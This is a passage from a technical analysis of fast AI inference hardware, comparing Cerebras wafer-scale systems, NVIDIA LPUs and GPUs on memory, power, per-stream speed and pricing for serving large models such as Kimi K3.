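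### More wafers and the CS-4

Each wafer added to the pipeline adds one crossing to every pass. At 5 microseconds per crossing, 20 wafers add 100 microseconds. Kimi K3, a newer model with about 3 trillion parameters, takes 59 wafers in Chieng's worked example, so its crossings would add 295 microseconds. At 1,000 passes per second, that would be about 30% of the available time. Speculative decoding reduces the delay per token, by half when a pass yields two tokens.

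Cerebras announced its next system, the CS-4, on August 18, 2026. It contains three WSE-3 Turbo wafers. Xie, Shan and Chu explain in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (2026) that these are the same 5-nanometre wafers as before, running at twice the clock speed and about twice the power. The table combines their figures with those in ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026). The dense figure for the Turbo is Cerebras's advertised 250 PFLOPS divided by the same factor of eight.

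| | CS-3 | CS-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers per system | 1 | 3 |
| SRAM per wafer | 44 GB | 44 GB |
| SRAM bandwidth per wafer | 21 PB/s | 43.2 PB/s |
| Dense 16-bit arithmetic per wafer | 15.6 PFLOPS | about 31 PFLOPS |
| Bandwidth off each wafer | 150 GB/s | 300 GB/s |
| Delay per crossing | 5 µs | 3 µs through switches, 2 µs by direct link |

To supply the extra power, Cerebras moved the last power converters to within half a millimetre of the wafer, compared with about 50 millimetres on a typical GPU board. Xie, Shan and Chu expect per-stream speed to nearly double. This is plausible because a faster clock speeds up both the reading of weights and the steps inside each region, which took most of the time in the Llama example.

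Crossings now take less time, partly because conversion to Ethernet is faster and partly because operators can connect the wafers directly in a chain, with no switches between them. A chain suits a pipeline, in which each wafer mostly sends data to the next. With 2-microsecond crossings, the 59 wafers of the Kimi K3 example would lose 118 microseconds per pass instead of 295. Xie, Shan and Chu think the 3-microsecond delay through switches and the limited bandwidth still rule out dividing a layer's experts among wafers, and they expect pipeline parallelism to remain the only workable arrangement.

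The CS-4 has no more memory per wafer than the CS-3, and memory has become the hardest thing for Cerebras to increase. The company's first wafer had 18 GB of SRAM, its second 40 GB and its third 44 GB. SRAM cells have almost stopped shrinking from one manufacturing process to the next, so a newer process would add little memory. Cerebras plans to stack DRAM, the type of memory used in ordinary memory chips, on top of the wafer in a later system, the CS-6.

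Until then, it can hand part of the work to other machines. The CS-4 can leave prefill to AMD or Amazon hardware and receive the finished KV cache, much as NVIDIA's LPX racks can with Rubin GPUs. Cerebras also says it supports attention–FFN disaggregation, which would move the KV cache off the wafer but send every token back and forth over the slow links many times. With any such mixture, the buyer fixes the ratio of prefill to decode hardware at purchase, but the ratio that users need keeps changing.

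### Speeds with large models

The published speeds come from different testers and different systems, so they don't form a single series.

| Model | Parameters | System | Tokens/s per stream | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 4 CS-3s | 450 | Artificial Analysis, August 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | CS-4 | over 4,400 | Cerebras, August 2026 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion, 32 billion active | about 20 CS-3s | 981 | Artificial Analysis, May 2026 |
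| GPT-5.6 Sol | not published | Cerebras, type not stated | up to 750 | OpenAI, August 2026 |

GPT-OSS-120B is the fastest by a wide margin, but it is a small model by current standards and uses only about 5 billion parameters for each token. StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4* reports that Cerebras based its main advertising claim, up to 30 times the speed of GPUs, on this model, which makes the claim weak evidence about larger models. According to Gear Live, Cerebras made the measurement itself and did not name the GPU systems it compared against.

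The Kimi K2.6 figure is stronger evidence, because an outside firm, Artificial Analysis, measured it on a model of frontier size. Cerebras (2026) announced on May 19 that its speed was 6.7 times that of the next-fastest provider, a GPU cloud, and 23 times the median. Those ratios imply about 146 tokens per second for the GPU cloud and about 43 for the median. George Cameron, a co-founder of Artificial Analysis, called it the fastest result the firm had measured on a trillion-parameter model. Cerebras stored the weights at 4 bits each, did the arithmetic at 16 bits and used speculative decoding.

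At 981 tokens per second, each token takes about 1 millisecond. Twenty crossings between wafers would take at most a tenth of that, and less if speculative decoding yields more than one token per pass, so most of the time goes on work inside the wafers. As a rough comparison, Cerebras's public service ran Gemma 4 31B, which has almost the same number of active parameters, at 882 tokens per second, though with a much longer context. A pipeline's speed seems to depend much more on how many parameters each token uses than on the model's total.

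The Kimi test had favourable conditions too. Artificial Analysis used a private endpoint and prompts of 10,000 tokens, whereas Xie and colleagues found a median input of about 96,000 tokens in about 432,000 requests from coding agents. Cerebras offered K2.6 only to business customers, on a trial basis. A company representative told VentureBeat that traffic on a public service is unpredictable, and that a single user could in effect take over the whole cluster.

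Artificial Analysis timed a complete response with 500 tokens of output after a 10,000-token prompt. Cerebras took 5.6 seconds, including the model's reasoning, and Moonshot's own service took 163.7 seconds. Generating the 500 tokens took half a second of Cerebras's time, and prefill and reasoning took the rest.

OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) introduced Ultrafast on August 13, a service tier that lets paying customers run GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading commercial model, on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens per second. That is up to 14 times as fast as the standard tier, which implies about 54 tokens per second for standard users. Before this, such speeds usually required a smaller model. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which OpenAI released in February 2026, reached 2,000 tokens per second on Cerebras but was less than a tenth of the size of the full GPT-5.3-Codex, according to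 Xie and colleagues.

Ultrafast began as a preview for selected customers. OpenAI, which has committed to buying 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity, says it will widen access as capacity grows. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, but Cerebras lists it as an example of a model with several trillion parameters. The tier opened five days before Cerebras announced the CS-4, so it probably started on CS-3s. OpenAI gave a maximum speed ("up to 750") but not a typical one.

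### Can very large models pass 1,000 tokens per second?

In mid-May 2026, shortly before Cerebras announced the Kimi result, Xie and colleagues predicted that OpenAI models with more than a trillion parameters would run at less than 1,000 tokens per second, assuming agents' workloads and a context window of a million tokens. The prediction has held up on the CS-3. Both later figures for models of that size, 981 and 750 tokens per second, are below 1,000, even though the Kimi test used far shorter prompts.

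In August, Xie, Shan and Chu forecast that the CS-4 would reach nearly 4,000 tokens per second on frontier models, double the 2,000 they gave for the CS-3. Their CS-3 figure looks too high, because the fastest measurement of a trillion-parameter model on CS-3s is 981 tokens per second. Doubling that measurement gives about 2,000, which is compatible with Chieng's statement in October that Cerebras runs models with several trillion parameters at 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second or more. Chieng works for Cerebras and does not name a tester. No outside firm appears to have published a speed for a trillion-parameter model on the CS-4 by early December 2026.

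For still larger models there are only projections. When it launched the CS-4, Cerebras (2026) projected more than 1,000 tokens per second for models above 10 trillion parameters, and labelled the figure an extrapolation from internal tests. At 4 bits per weight, 10 trillion parameters fill at least 114 wafers. The crossings between wafers, at 2 microseconds each, take 0.23 milliseconds per pass. That leaves about three-quarters of a millisecond for everything else at 1,000 tokens per second.

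Cerebras' product page *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster* claims the same speed for models with more than 50 trillion parameters. Such a model would fill at least 568 wafers, and the crossings between them alone would take 1.1 milliseconds. Even if the work on each wafer took no time, the system could complete at most about 880 passes per second. It could exceed 1,000 tokens per second only if speculative decoding yielded more than one token per pass, or if the weights took up less than 4 bits each. Cerebras plans the CS-5 for 2027, with a new wafer and a target of up to 5,000 tokens per second on the largest current models.

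## How many chips one copy of a frontier model needs

Wafers and LPUs are fast only when the weights they use are already in their SRAM, so the whole model has to fit there. The smallest installation (one set of machines holding one full copy of a model's weights) that can run a frontier model this way is therefore very large, even if it serves a single stream. Its size is easiest to calculate for Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, because the model's weights are public and Cerebras has published a layout for it.

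### Fitting Kimi K3 onto 59 wafers

Chieng rounds the model up to 3 trillion parameters and stores each one at 4 bits. That comes to 1.5 TB, or just over 34 wafers' worth of SRAM. K3 has 93 layers, so each layer takes up about 16 GB.

The number of layers that fit on a wafer depends on how they handle earlier tokens. In 24 layers, which Chieng calls dense, each new token can attend directly to all the earlier ones. These full-attention layers need a KV cache that grows with the context, so Chieng puts one on each wafer and leaves the rest of the memory for caches. The other 69 layers use linear attention, which condenses the earlier text into a record of fixed size. Two of these fit on a wafer, taking up 32 of its 44 GB. The linear-attention layers therefore need 35 wafers and the full-attention layers need 24, for a total of 59.

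Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* model card. At exactly 4 bits each, they would take up 1.4 TB. But the 4-bit format adds a scale factor for every 32 weights, and the attention weights and some of the experts stay at higher precision, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. This raises the total to about 1.5 TB.

### How many streams fit

Each full-attention wafer has 28 GB left after its 16 GB of weights. K3's full-attention layers use multi-head latent attention (MLA), which compresses what a layer must remember about a token into one short list of numbers. The model's published settings give 512 numbers for the compressed content and 64 for an additional key, or 576 in all. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), by the group behind the serving software SGLang, gives a matching figure of about 27 kilobytes per token for all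 24 layers at two bytes per number. Chieng assumes an 8-bit cache, so each token takes up 576 bytes on each full-attention wafer:

streams ≈ 28 GB ÷ (576 bytes × tokens of context)

A request of 256,000 tokens takes up 147 MB on each of these wafers, so about 190 such streams fit.

The linear-attention wafers also limit the number of streams. LMSYS puts the fixed record at 64 kilobytes for each of the layer's 96 heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, so every stream needs 6.3 MB per layer, however short its context. A wafer with two such layers has 12 GB free, enough for about 950 streams. Below roughly 51,000 tokens of context, this limit applies before the other one.

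| Context per stream (tokens) | Cache on each full-attention wafer | Streams that fit on 59 wafers |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6 MB | 950 |
| 64,000 | 37 MB | 760 |
| 96,000 | 55 MB | 506 |
| 128,000 | 74 MB | 380 |
| 256,000 | 147 MB | 190 |
| 1,000,000 | 576 MB | 48 |

These are upper limits, because programs, intermediate results and any draft model for speculative decoding also take up space. A 16-bit cache would halve every figure except the first.

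In the last row, Cerebras has too little memory to keep K3's pipeline busy. With one layer per stage, the pipeline needs at least 93 streams, but at a million tokens of context the memory holds only 48, so about half of the stages would be idle at any moment. The finer stages that Cerebras uses in production make the shortage worse.

The table counts only streams that are generating text, but an agent spends part of its time waiting for tools. During a long wait, the system can move the agent's cache to ordinary server memory. Each wafer moves only its own layer's cache, and those 147 MB take about a millisecond over a CS-3's external links. One installation could therefore keep many more sessions open than the table shows, if most of them are waiting.

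### How long agents' contexts are

The number of streams an installation can serve in practice depends on how much context agents use. Xie and colleagues collected 432,000 requests, containing about 80 billion tokens in total, from coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. The median request was about 96,000 tokens long, and almost half of the requests were longer than 128,000 tokens, the most that Cerebras accepted on its public service in May 2026. If both figures are right, few requests were between 96,000 and 128,000 tokens long. Many sessions began with more than 100,000 tokens because the agent software had loaded instructions and tool descriptions before the user's task began.

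The median understates the memory required, because long requests take up a disproportionate share of it. Dividing the total tokens by the number of requests gives a mean of about 185,000. At that average length, the 59 wafers could hold about 260 streams. Cerebras plans its service around an average of 64,000 tokens, which would allow 760 streams. Xie and colleagues think Cerebras's figure is low because the company has mostly run models that could not accept more than 128,000 tokens.

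The sample covers only coding agents, but context builds up in any long agent session because the software adds each turn's output to the next turn's input. NVIDIA shows context reaching hundreds of thousands of tokens in sessions with hundreds of turns. An operator can save memory by limiting the context. Xie, Shan and Chu expect OpenAI to do this when it runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware, with a window of 256,000 tokens instead of the full million.

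### The same model on LPUs and GPUs

An LP30 holds 500 MB, so K3's weights would fill 3,000 of them. That takes 12 LPX racks, which would have 36 GB left over. A K3 stream with 256,000 tokens needs about 4 GB, of which 3.5 GB is KV cache and the rest is linear-attention records, so the 12 racks could hold about nine such streams. Matching the 190 streams of the Cerebras installation would take about 4,500 chips in 18 racks.

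Even those figures may be too low. The LP30 doesn't support number formats smaller than 8 bits, according to ServeTheHome's *Decoding the Future of Inference At NVIDIA*. If the weights must also be stored in 8 bits, they alone would fill 6,000 chips. Cerebras expands Kimi K2.6's 4-bit weights to 16 bits for the arithmetic, but it is unclear whether an LP30 could expand 4-bit weights at full speed. NVIDIA plans to add a 4-bit format with the LP35 in 2027.

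For very large models, NVIDIA prefers to keep attention and the KV caches on GPUs. This takes the caches out of SRAM but only slightly reduces the number of LPUs needed to hold the weights. LMSYS puts K3's attention weights at about 72 GB, which is around 36 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 1.3% of the model. The LPUs would still have to hold nearly all of the rest.

Six GPUs with 288 GB of HBM each can hold K3's weights. Two more provide room for about 200 streams of 256,000 tokens each, slightly more than the 59 wafers can hold. This assumes that the GPUs split each stream's cache among them. When operators split each layer across GPUs in the usual way, every GPU keeps a full copy of an MLA cache. LMSYS instead has each of eight GPUs store the cache for every eighth token, which makes room for about 7.9 times as much context.

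Xie and colleagues compared wafers and GPUs at equal cost, using DeepSeek V4, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. For the price of 24 CS-3 systems, a customer could buy five racks of GB300s, the GPU generation before Rubin. The 24 wafers have 1.06 TB of SRAM. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 0.8 TB of that, leaving about 0.26 TB for caches. Each GB300 rack has 20 TB of HBM, with more than 19 TB left after loading the weights. Together, the five racks run five copies of the model and have over 350 times as much room for caches as the wafers, which hold one copy.

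In August, Xie, Shan and Chu repeated the calculation for DeepSeek V4 Pro with a context window of a million tokens. They found that the model needs at least about 20 wafers, and about 40 to serve 256 simultaneous requests.

### Silicon and power

Comparing 59 chips with 4,500 or 8 is not very informative because the chips differ so much in size. A WSE-3 takes up most of a silicon wafer. The LP30 is close to the maximum field size of 858 square millimetres, and a standard wafer has room for about 60 chips of that size. According to SemiAnalysis, a Rubin GPU has two processor dies of about that size and two smaller dies for its external links.

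Power is harder to compare because NVIDIA has not published a figure for the LP30. More Than Moore mentions one analyst's estimate of 600 watts per chip but could not confirm it. Xie, Shan and Chu give 125 to 135 kilowatts for a three-wafer CS-4 rack. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* cites a similar estimate and adds that this is about half what comparable NVIDIA and AMD racks draw. For a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, that implies 3.3 to 3.9 kilowatts per GPU, including each GPU's share of the power used by the rest of the rack.

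| Kimi K3 at 4 bits per weight | WSE-3 Turbo | LP30 | Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for the weights alone | 47 | 3,000 | 6 |
| Chips for the weights and 190 streams of 256,000 tokens | 59 | about 4,500 | 8 |
| Processor silicon for those streams | 59 wafers | about 75 wafers | about 0.3 wafers |
| Power for those streams | about 2.6 MW | about 2.7 MW (chips only) | about 30 kW |

The first row assumes two whole layers on each Cerebras wafer, and the silicon row excludes chips that fail testing. The LPUs needed to hold the weights alone would take up 50 wafers and draw 1.8 megawatts, while the six GPUs would take up a fifth of a wafer and draw 20 to 23 kilowatts.

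The two SRAM designs use roughly the same amount of silicon, although one has about 75 times as many chips as the other. The eight GPUs' HBM adds roughly one and a half wafers of silicon, assuming its 768 dies cover about 120 square millimetres each. Even with the HBM included, the SRAM machines need more than 30 times as much silicon as the GPUs and nearly 100 times as much power to hold the same streams.

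Some wafers are also harder to get than others. Rubin needs TSMC's 3-nanometre process and HBM, and both are in short supply. The LP30 uses neither, so NVIDIA can make LPUs without making fewer GPUs, as Patel and colleagues point out. The WSE-3 uses an older 5-nanometre process.

The GPUs would also serve these streams much more slowly. Eight Rubin GPUs would take about 15 milliseconds to read their nearly full memory once, which limits each stream to fewer than 70 passes per second. Cerebras claims 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per second or more for models of this size. GPUs are faster when they serve only one stream, and LMSYS reached 113 tokens per second this way with K3, or about 423 with speculative decoding. In practice, operators use many more than eight GPUs, and Moonshot recommends at least 64. A group of 64 would draw 210 to 250 kilowatts, still about a tenth of the wafers' power.

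### Why SRAM stays scarce

For decades, each new manufacturing process let chipmakers fit more SRAM into the same area. That has almost stopped, which is why Cerebras's third wafer holds only 10% more SRAM than its second. Xie and colleagues note that the move from 7 to 5 nanometres between those two wafers raised the number of logic transistors by about 50%. They report that SRAM cells on TSMC's most common 3-nanometre process are no smaller than at 5 nanometres, and they see no improvement at 2 nanometres either.

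An SRAM cell normally has six transistors, which must match each other closely to hold a bit reliably, so engineers can't shrink them as freely as other circuits. A cell of DRAM, the memory in HBM, needs only one transistor and a capacitor. One HBM stack of 12 DRAM dies holds 36 GB, almost as much as a Cerebras wafer, and a GPU typically has eight stacks.

Gear Live's *Cerebras Built a Chip the Size of a Dinner Plate* (2026) explains that Cerebras could give more of the wafer to memory only by removing cores. Even if SRAM took up all of the silicon instead of half, leaving no room for cores, a wafer would hold about 88 GB, and K3's weights would still fill 18 wafers.

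### Stacking memory on the processor

Since the chips can't get any wider, both companies plan to stack silicon vertically. Hybrid bonding joins two pieces of silicon face to face through a dense grid of tiny copper contacts, so data can pass between them almost as it would within one chip.

Accounts of NVIDIA's plan for the LP40 differ. In March 2026, Patel and colleagues reported that the chip would have a layer of DRAM from SK Hynix, only slightly slower than SRAM. In May, Xie and colleagues wrote that the added layer would be SRAM. DRAM stores far more than SRAM in the same area, so the choice greatly affects capacity. ServeTheHome gives 2028 as the date for the LP40.

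Cerebras expects the DRAM planned for the CS-6 to make installations about ten times smaller. For K3, that would mean six wafers with around 430 GB each. DRAM should be dense enough for that. If a 3 GB die covers about 120 square millimetres, as assumed above, one layer across the whole wafer would hold more than 1 TB.

The slower memory need not reduce speed much. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, or about 52 GB at 4 bits. If each layer's weights are spread across the whole wafer, reading those 52 GB in a tenth of a millisecond would take about 520 TB/s, roughly an eightieth of the SRAM bandwidth of a WSE-3 Turbo. If Cerebras instead kept each layer in its own small region, only that region's share of the bandwidth would be available for reading the layer, and the DRAM would have to be many times faster. Using six wafers instead of 59 would also cut the time spent moving data between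 wafers by about a tenth of a millisecond per token.

The difficulty is manufacturing. Factories routinely bond wafers that they later cut into chips, but Cerebras would have to bond one that stays whole. Xie and colleagues doubt the timing and the feasibility because of the heat and mechanical stress. DRAM also loses its charge faster when it is hot, and it would sit against a processor that draws over 20 kilowatts. The CS-5 is due in 2027, and Cerebras has given no date for its successor, the CS-6. Stacked memory is therefore unlikely to help either company before 2028.

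### Giving the SRAM less to hold

Model developers have made faster progress in shrinking caches. At the same precision, K3 needs about 27 kilobytes of cache per token, compared with 360 for Mistral Large 2. Storing the cache at 8 bits instead of 16 halves its size. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* reports that this raised the amount of context its GPUs could hold for Kimi K2.6 from 686,000 tokens to 1.37 million. The conversion took extra work, and a single stream slowed from 137 to 125 tokens per second.

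Linear attention makes an even larger difference at long contexts. K3 uses a version called Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). For each new token, a KDA layer looks up what its record already holds for that token's key, compares this with the new value and stores only the difference. Older information fades. The record never grows, but it cannot preserve every detail of a long text, so developers keep some full-attention layers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model that combines KDA and full attention in a ratio of three to one, close to K3's 69 to 24.

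If all of K3's layers used MLA, each would need its own wafer to leave room for 190 long streams, and the total would be 93 wafers instead of 59. Kimi K2.5, an earlier model with about a trillion parameters, uses MLA in all 61 of its layers. Its weights take up 0.5 TB at 4 bits, and 190 streams of 256,000 tokens would need another 1.7 TB. K3 would need 1.5 TB for its weights and less than 0.8 TB for the same streams, so the two totals are almost the same. With linear attention, Moonshot could nearly triple the model's size without needing more memory at that load. An installation with only a few streams, though, needs about three times as much memory for K3 as for K2.5.

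Sparse attention, a related technique, does less to reduce the memory a model needs. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, uses it in place of K3's 24 MLA layers. A small extra component chooses which earlier tokens each new token will refer to, so the hardware reads less of the cache, but SRAM chips could already read the cache quickly. The system still has to store the whole cache, because a later token may refer to any part of it.

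Operators can also move the caches to machines with HBM, which Xie, Shan and Chu see as a way around the CS-4's small memory. This would reduce the number of wafers K3 needs from 59 to 47. The approach would work better for K3 than for older models, because each token would make only 24 round trips to the other machines. At 3 microseconds per crossing, the trips would add 0.14 milliseconds per pass, plus the time for the attention itself.

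None of this makes the weights smaller, and current models are poorly suited to SRAM because they store many parameters that any given token doesn't use. K3 selects 16 of its 896 experts for each token and uses less than 4% of its parameters. The unused experts matter little on a GPU, where memory is plentiful, but on a wafer they take up the same expensive SRAM as the ones in use. A model designed for SRAM would have fewer parameters in total and use a larger share of them for each token. It would probably be less capable than a sparse model with the same number of active parameters, since developers add experts to improve quality.

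GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, OpenAI's small model for Cerebras hardware, has the same architecture as GPT-OSS-120B, according to Xie and colleagues. Its weights would take up about 60 GB at 4 bits and fit on two wafers. Its context window is 128,000 tokens, too short for almost half of the coding requests in their sample.

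## What speed costs in total output, power and money

The owner of an inference machine can sell a few fast streams or many slow ones, mainly by changing the batch size. Xie and colleagues compare the two extremes to a Ferrari and a bus. Across batch sizes, total throughput falls as per-stream speed rises, and each point on this curve is a service the owner could offer.

### The shape of the curve

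Suppose eight Rubin GPUs run a dense model with 50 GB of weights. Each token takes 400 steps, with a 10-microsecond delay per step, and each stream has a 3.5 GB KV cache, about what Kimi K3 needs for 256,000 tokens. One pass then takes 0.33 milliseconds to read the weights, 4 milliseconds for the delays and 0.023 milliseconds to read each stream's cache.

| Streams | Time per pass | Tokens/s per stream | Total tokens/s |
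|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 18.0 ms | 56 | 33,300 |
| 100 | 6.6 ms | 151 | 15,100 |
| 10 | 4.6 ms | 220 | 2,200 |
| 1 | 4.3 ms | 230 | 230 |

Going from 600 streams to 100 makes each stream 2.7 times as fast but cuts total output by a little over half. Going from 100 to 10 makes each stream only 45% faster and cuts the remaining output by 85%. Going from 10 to one adds 5% to the speed and reduces output by another nine-tenths. Plotted against speed per stream, total output falls gently at first, then almost vertically as the machine nears its top speed.

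SemiAnalysis traces such curves for real machines in a public benchmark called InferenceX. Xie and colleagues report that a rack of NVIDIA's GB300 GPUs has 20 times the throughput of older H100s at 40 tokens per second per stream, and 100 times at 120 tokens per second. The ratio grows because the H100s are much closer to their top speed at 120 tokens per second.

### How fast chips move the curve

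SRAM machines produce more total output than GPUs when each stream runs fast, and they reach speeds that no GPU can. At low speeds per stream, SRAM machines produce less than GPUs because they have too little memory to hold as many streams at once.

Vendors tend to quote performance figures for high speeds. Techzine's *Nvidia’s Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026) reports that NVIDIA claims 35 times the throughput per megawatt for LPX racks combined with Rubin GPUs, and that it aims for up to 1,500 tokens per second for agents that communicate with one another. The throughput ratio depends on the speed at which NVIDIA calculates it, as the GB300 comparison shows.

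Cerebras claims up to 10 times the CS-3's throughput per watt for the CS-4. But the new wafers run at twice the clock speed on about twice the power, so they do roughly the same amount of work per watt. The tenfold gain therefore can't hold at every generation speed. It probably applies near the CS-3's top generation speed, where the older machine's throughput drops sharply.

A buyer who already has ordinary GPU service needs a different comparison, between GPUs at their usual speed and fast hardware at its own speed. Call this factor c:

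c = total tokens per second from GPUs at standard speed ÷ total tokens per second from fast hardware, for the same budget

If total output on a fixed budget falls by a factor of c and each stream runs s times as fast, the number of streams falls by a factor of c × s. With a c of 5 and a twentyfold speedup, a budget that supports 100 ordinary streams supports only one fast stream. The budget can be in dollars or megawatts, and c may differ between the two.

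### What providers charge for speed

Prices give an indirect estimate of lost throughput. If a provider earned the same profit margin on every tier, a token that cost three times as much to produce would sell for three times as much. Providers probably take a larger margin on fast tiers, so the price multiple is probably an upper limit on the cost multiple.

| Service | Price relative to standard | Speed relative to standard |
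|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, priority tier, March 2026 | 2× | about 1.5× |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode, at first | 6× | 2.5× |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fast mode, May 2026 | 6× | 1.75× |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | 2× | 2.5× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast mode | 2× | up to 2.5× |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Ultrafast | 6× | up to 8× |

Anthropic's fast mode for Opus 4.6 originally delivered more than 100 tokens per second, compared with about 40 for standard service. By May 2026 it had slowed to about 70, at the same price. Xie and colleagues got these figures with help from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many model providers. In April, fast mode accounted for 80% of their firm's AI spending, which peaked at an annual rate of $10 million. Many of the firm's engineers refused to switch to the newer Opus 4.7 because it had no fast version.

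Anthropic charged only twice the standard price for the same advertised speedup on Opus 4.8, according to *What is GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast?* (aishwari, 2026). This suggests much of the earlier premium was profit, though better software may explain part of the drop. Xie and colleagues had already guessed that the Opus 4.6 mode was Anthropic's most profitable product.

OpenAI's price multiple has been steadier. Its priority tier cost twice the standard rate for GPT-5.4 and was about 1.5 times as fast, according to *Service tiers on Open AI providers* (2026), a guide for users of the Discourse forum software. On July 30, 2026, OpenAI renamed the tier Fast mode and raised its speed for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists that model at $10 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. The later terms in OpenAI's *Fast mode* give a promotional price of $8 and $40,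 still twice the standard rate.

The advertised 2.5-times speedup is a maximum, which aishwari calculates to be about 134 tokens per second. OpenAI guarantees its enterprise customers only a little over 80. It doesn't guarantee any speed for the fast mode of GPT-6 Astra, its largest model in this price list.

OpenAI also limits how quickly customers can increase their use of Fast mode. Above a million input tokens per minute, it advises them to grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes, and it may serve the excess at standard speed and price. To keep batches small during a surge, an operator must hold machines in reserve, and idle machines add to the cost of every fast token. For work that can wait, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Batch and Flex tiers at half price.

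OpenAI gave no price when it previewed Ultrafast for GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware, but the Ultrafast version of the later GPT-6.1 Sol has one. IT之家's *OpenAI推出GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast版* (2026) lists $12 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for up to 8 times the standard speed. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists standard rates of $2 and $10, so Ultrafast costs six times as much per token.

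It is unclear which hardware serves GPT-6.1 Sol at that speed, and the Ultrafast name no longer means that a model runs on Cerebras. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports that the Ultrafast tier of GPT-6 Astra runs on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, also at up to 8 times the standard speed. Harris, who works for NVIDIA, credits inference software that OpenAI improved with its own models. If the figure is right, GPUs can provide a good part of the speedup, but they haven't matched the fourteenfold speedup that OpenAI advertised on Cerebras. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, a post on Cerebras's blog, puts that Cerebras service at 5 times the speed of Opus 4.8 in fast mode, which implies about 150 tokens per second for Opus 4.8.

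The hourly cost of running one agent continuously rises faster than the price per token. If GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 50 tokens per second on the standard tier, an hour of continuous output would cost $1.80. At 8 times the speed and 6 times the price per token, an hour would cost $86 and produce 8 times as much text.

### More tokens from each pass

Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check, raises per-stream speed on GPUs, LPUs and wafers alike. The system keeps a drafted token if the large model assigns it at least as high a probability as the small model did. Otherwise it keeps the token with probability p ÷ q, where p is the large model's probability for the token and q is the small model's. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model assigns a higher probability than the small one does, in proportion to the difference.

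For example, the small model might propose "cat" 60% of the time where the large model would write it 30% of the time. The system then keeps half of those proposals, so "cat" appears 30% of the time, as it would with the large model alone.

If each drafted token passes with probability a, independently of the others, a draft of n tokens yields on average

tokens per pass = (1 − aⁿ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − a)

At an acceptance rate of 80%, doubling the draft from four tokens to eight raises the yield only from 3.4 tokens per pass to 4.3, because a single rejection discards all the drafted tokens after it. At 50%, four drafted tokens yield 1.9. These yields include the one token that the large model always supplies itself. LMSYS reports a 3.7-fold gain for Kimi K3 on a single stream.

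The effect on throughput depends on how busy the machine is. A GPU serving one stream has plenty of idle arithmetic capacity, so checking five tokens takes little longer than generating one. In the earlier Rubin example, arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights when each pass processes about 450 tokens, or about 90 streams with five tokens to check per stream. Beyond that point, every rejected token uses arithmetic capacity that another stream could have used.

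The technique is more useful in large batches when contexts are long, because the hardware can read a stream's cache once for all five tokens. On wafer-scale hardware, rejected tokens occupy pipeline stages, but each accepted token saves a pass through the layers and across every wafer. Providers can use the technique on both slow and fast tiers, so it should change c less than it changes the speeds.

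### Steinhardt's k² argument

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued that an operator who gives up a factor of k in throughput could make a model k² times as fast, up to fairly large values of k. Steinhardt's median guess was that future models would be about 5 times as fast as people when operators maximized throughput. Giving up a factor of 5 in throughput would then make them 125 times as fast as people.

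The square comes from how matrix multiplication scales. Suppose each chip holds an M × M block of weights and multiplies it by the activations of M tokens. The arithmetic grows with M³, but the data to move grows only with M². At the M where the two take equally long, the chip is fully busy. Shrinking M from there by a factor of k cuts the time for moving data to 1/k² and the time for arithmetic to 1/k³. Each step then takes 1/k² as long, but the arithmetic units are busy for only 1/k of that time. The layer is spread over k² times as many chips, and the batch is 1/k as large.

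This argument leaves out the fixed delay in each step, which tends to grow when a layer is split over 25 times as many chips. It also starts from a machine whose arithmetic units are fully busy, which is rarely the case for a service with long contexts. With 600 streams in the first table, the arithmetic would take less than half a millisecond of the 18-millisecond pass, and reading caches would take most of the rest.

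The rule predicts that a 2.5-fold speedup reduces throughput by a factor of 1.6 and an eightfold speedup reduces it by a factor of 2.8. OpenAI charges 2 and 6 times the standard price for those speeds, but these prices can't refute the rule because the difference could be profit.

The benchmark figures for GB300s and H100s are a harder test of the rule. The GB300's throughput is 20 times the H100's at 40 tokens per second and 100 times at 120. The GB300's own throughput can't be higher at the faster setting, so the H100's must fall by at least a factor of 5, while the rule predicts a factor of 1.7 for a tripling of speed.

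The prediction is more accurate for newer or idealised hardware. In the simulation by Davies and colleagues, shrinking the batch raises per-stream speed 46-fold, from 42 to 1,913 tokens per second. Assuming the chips' power draw stays the same, total throughput falls from 822,000 to roughly 60,000 tokens per second, a factor of about 14, compared with a predicted 6.7. But the simulation assumes much shorter delays than current software achieves.

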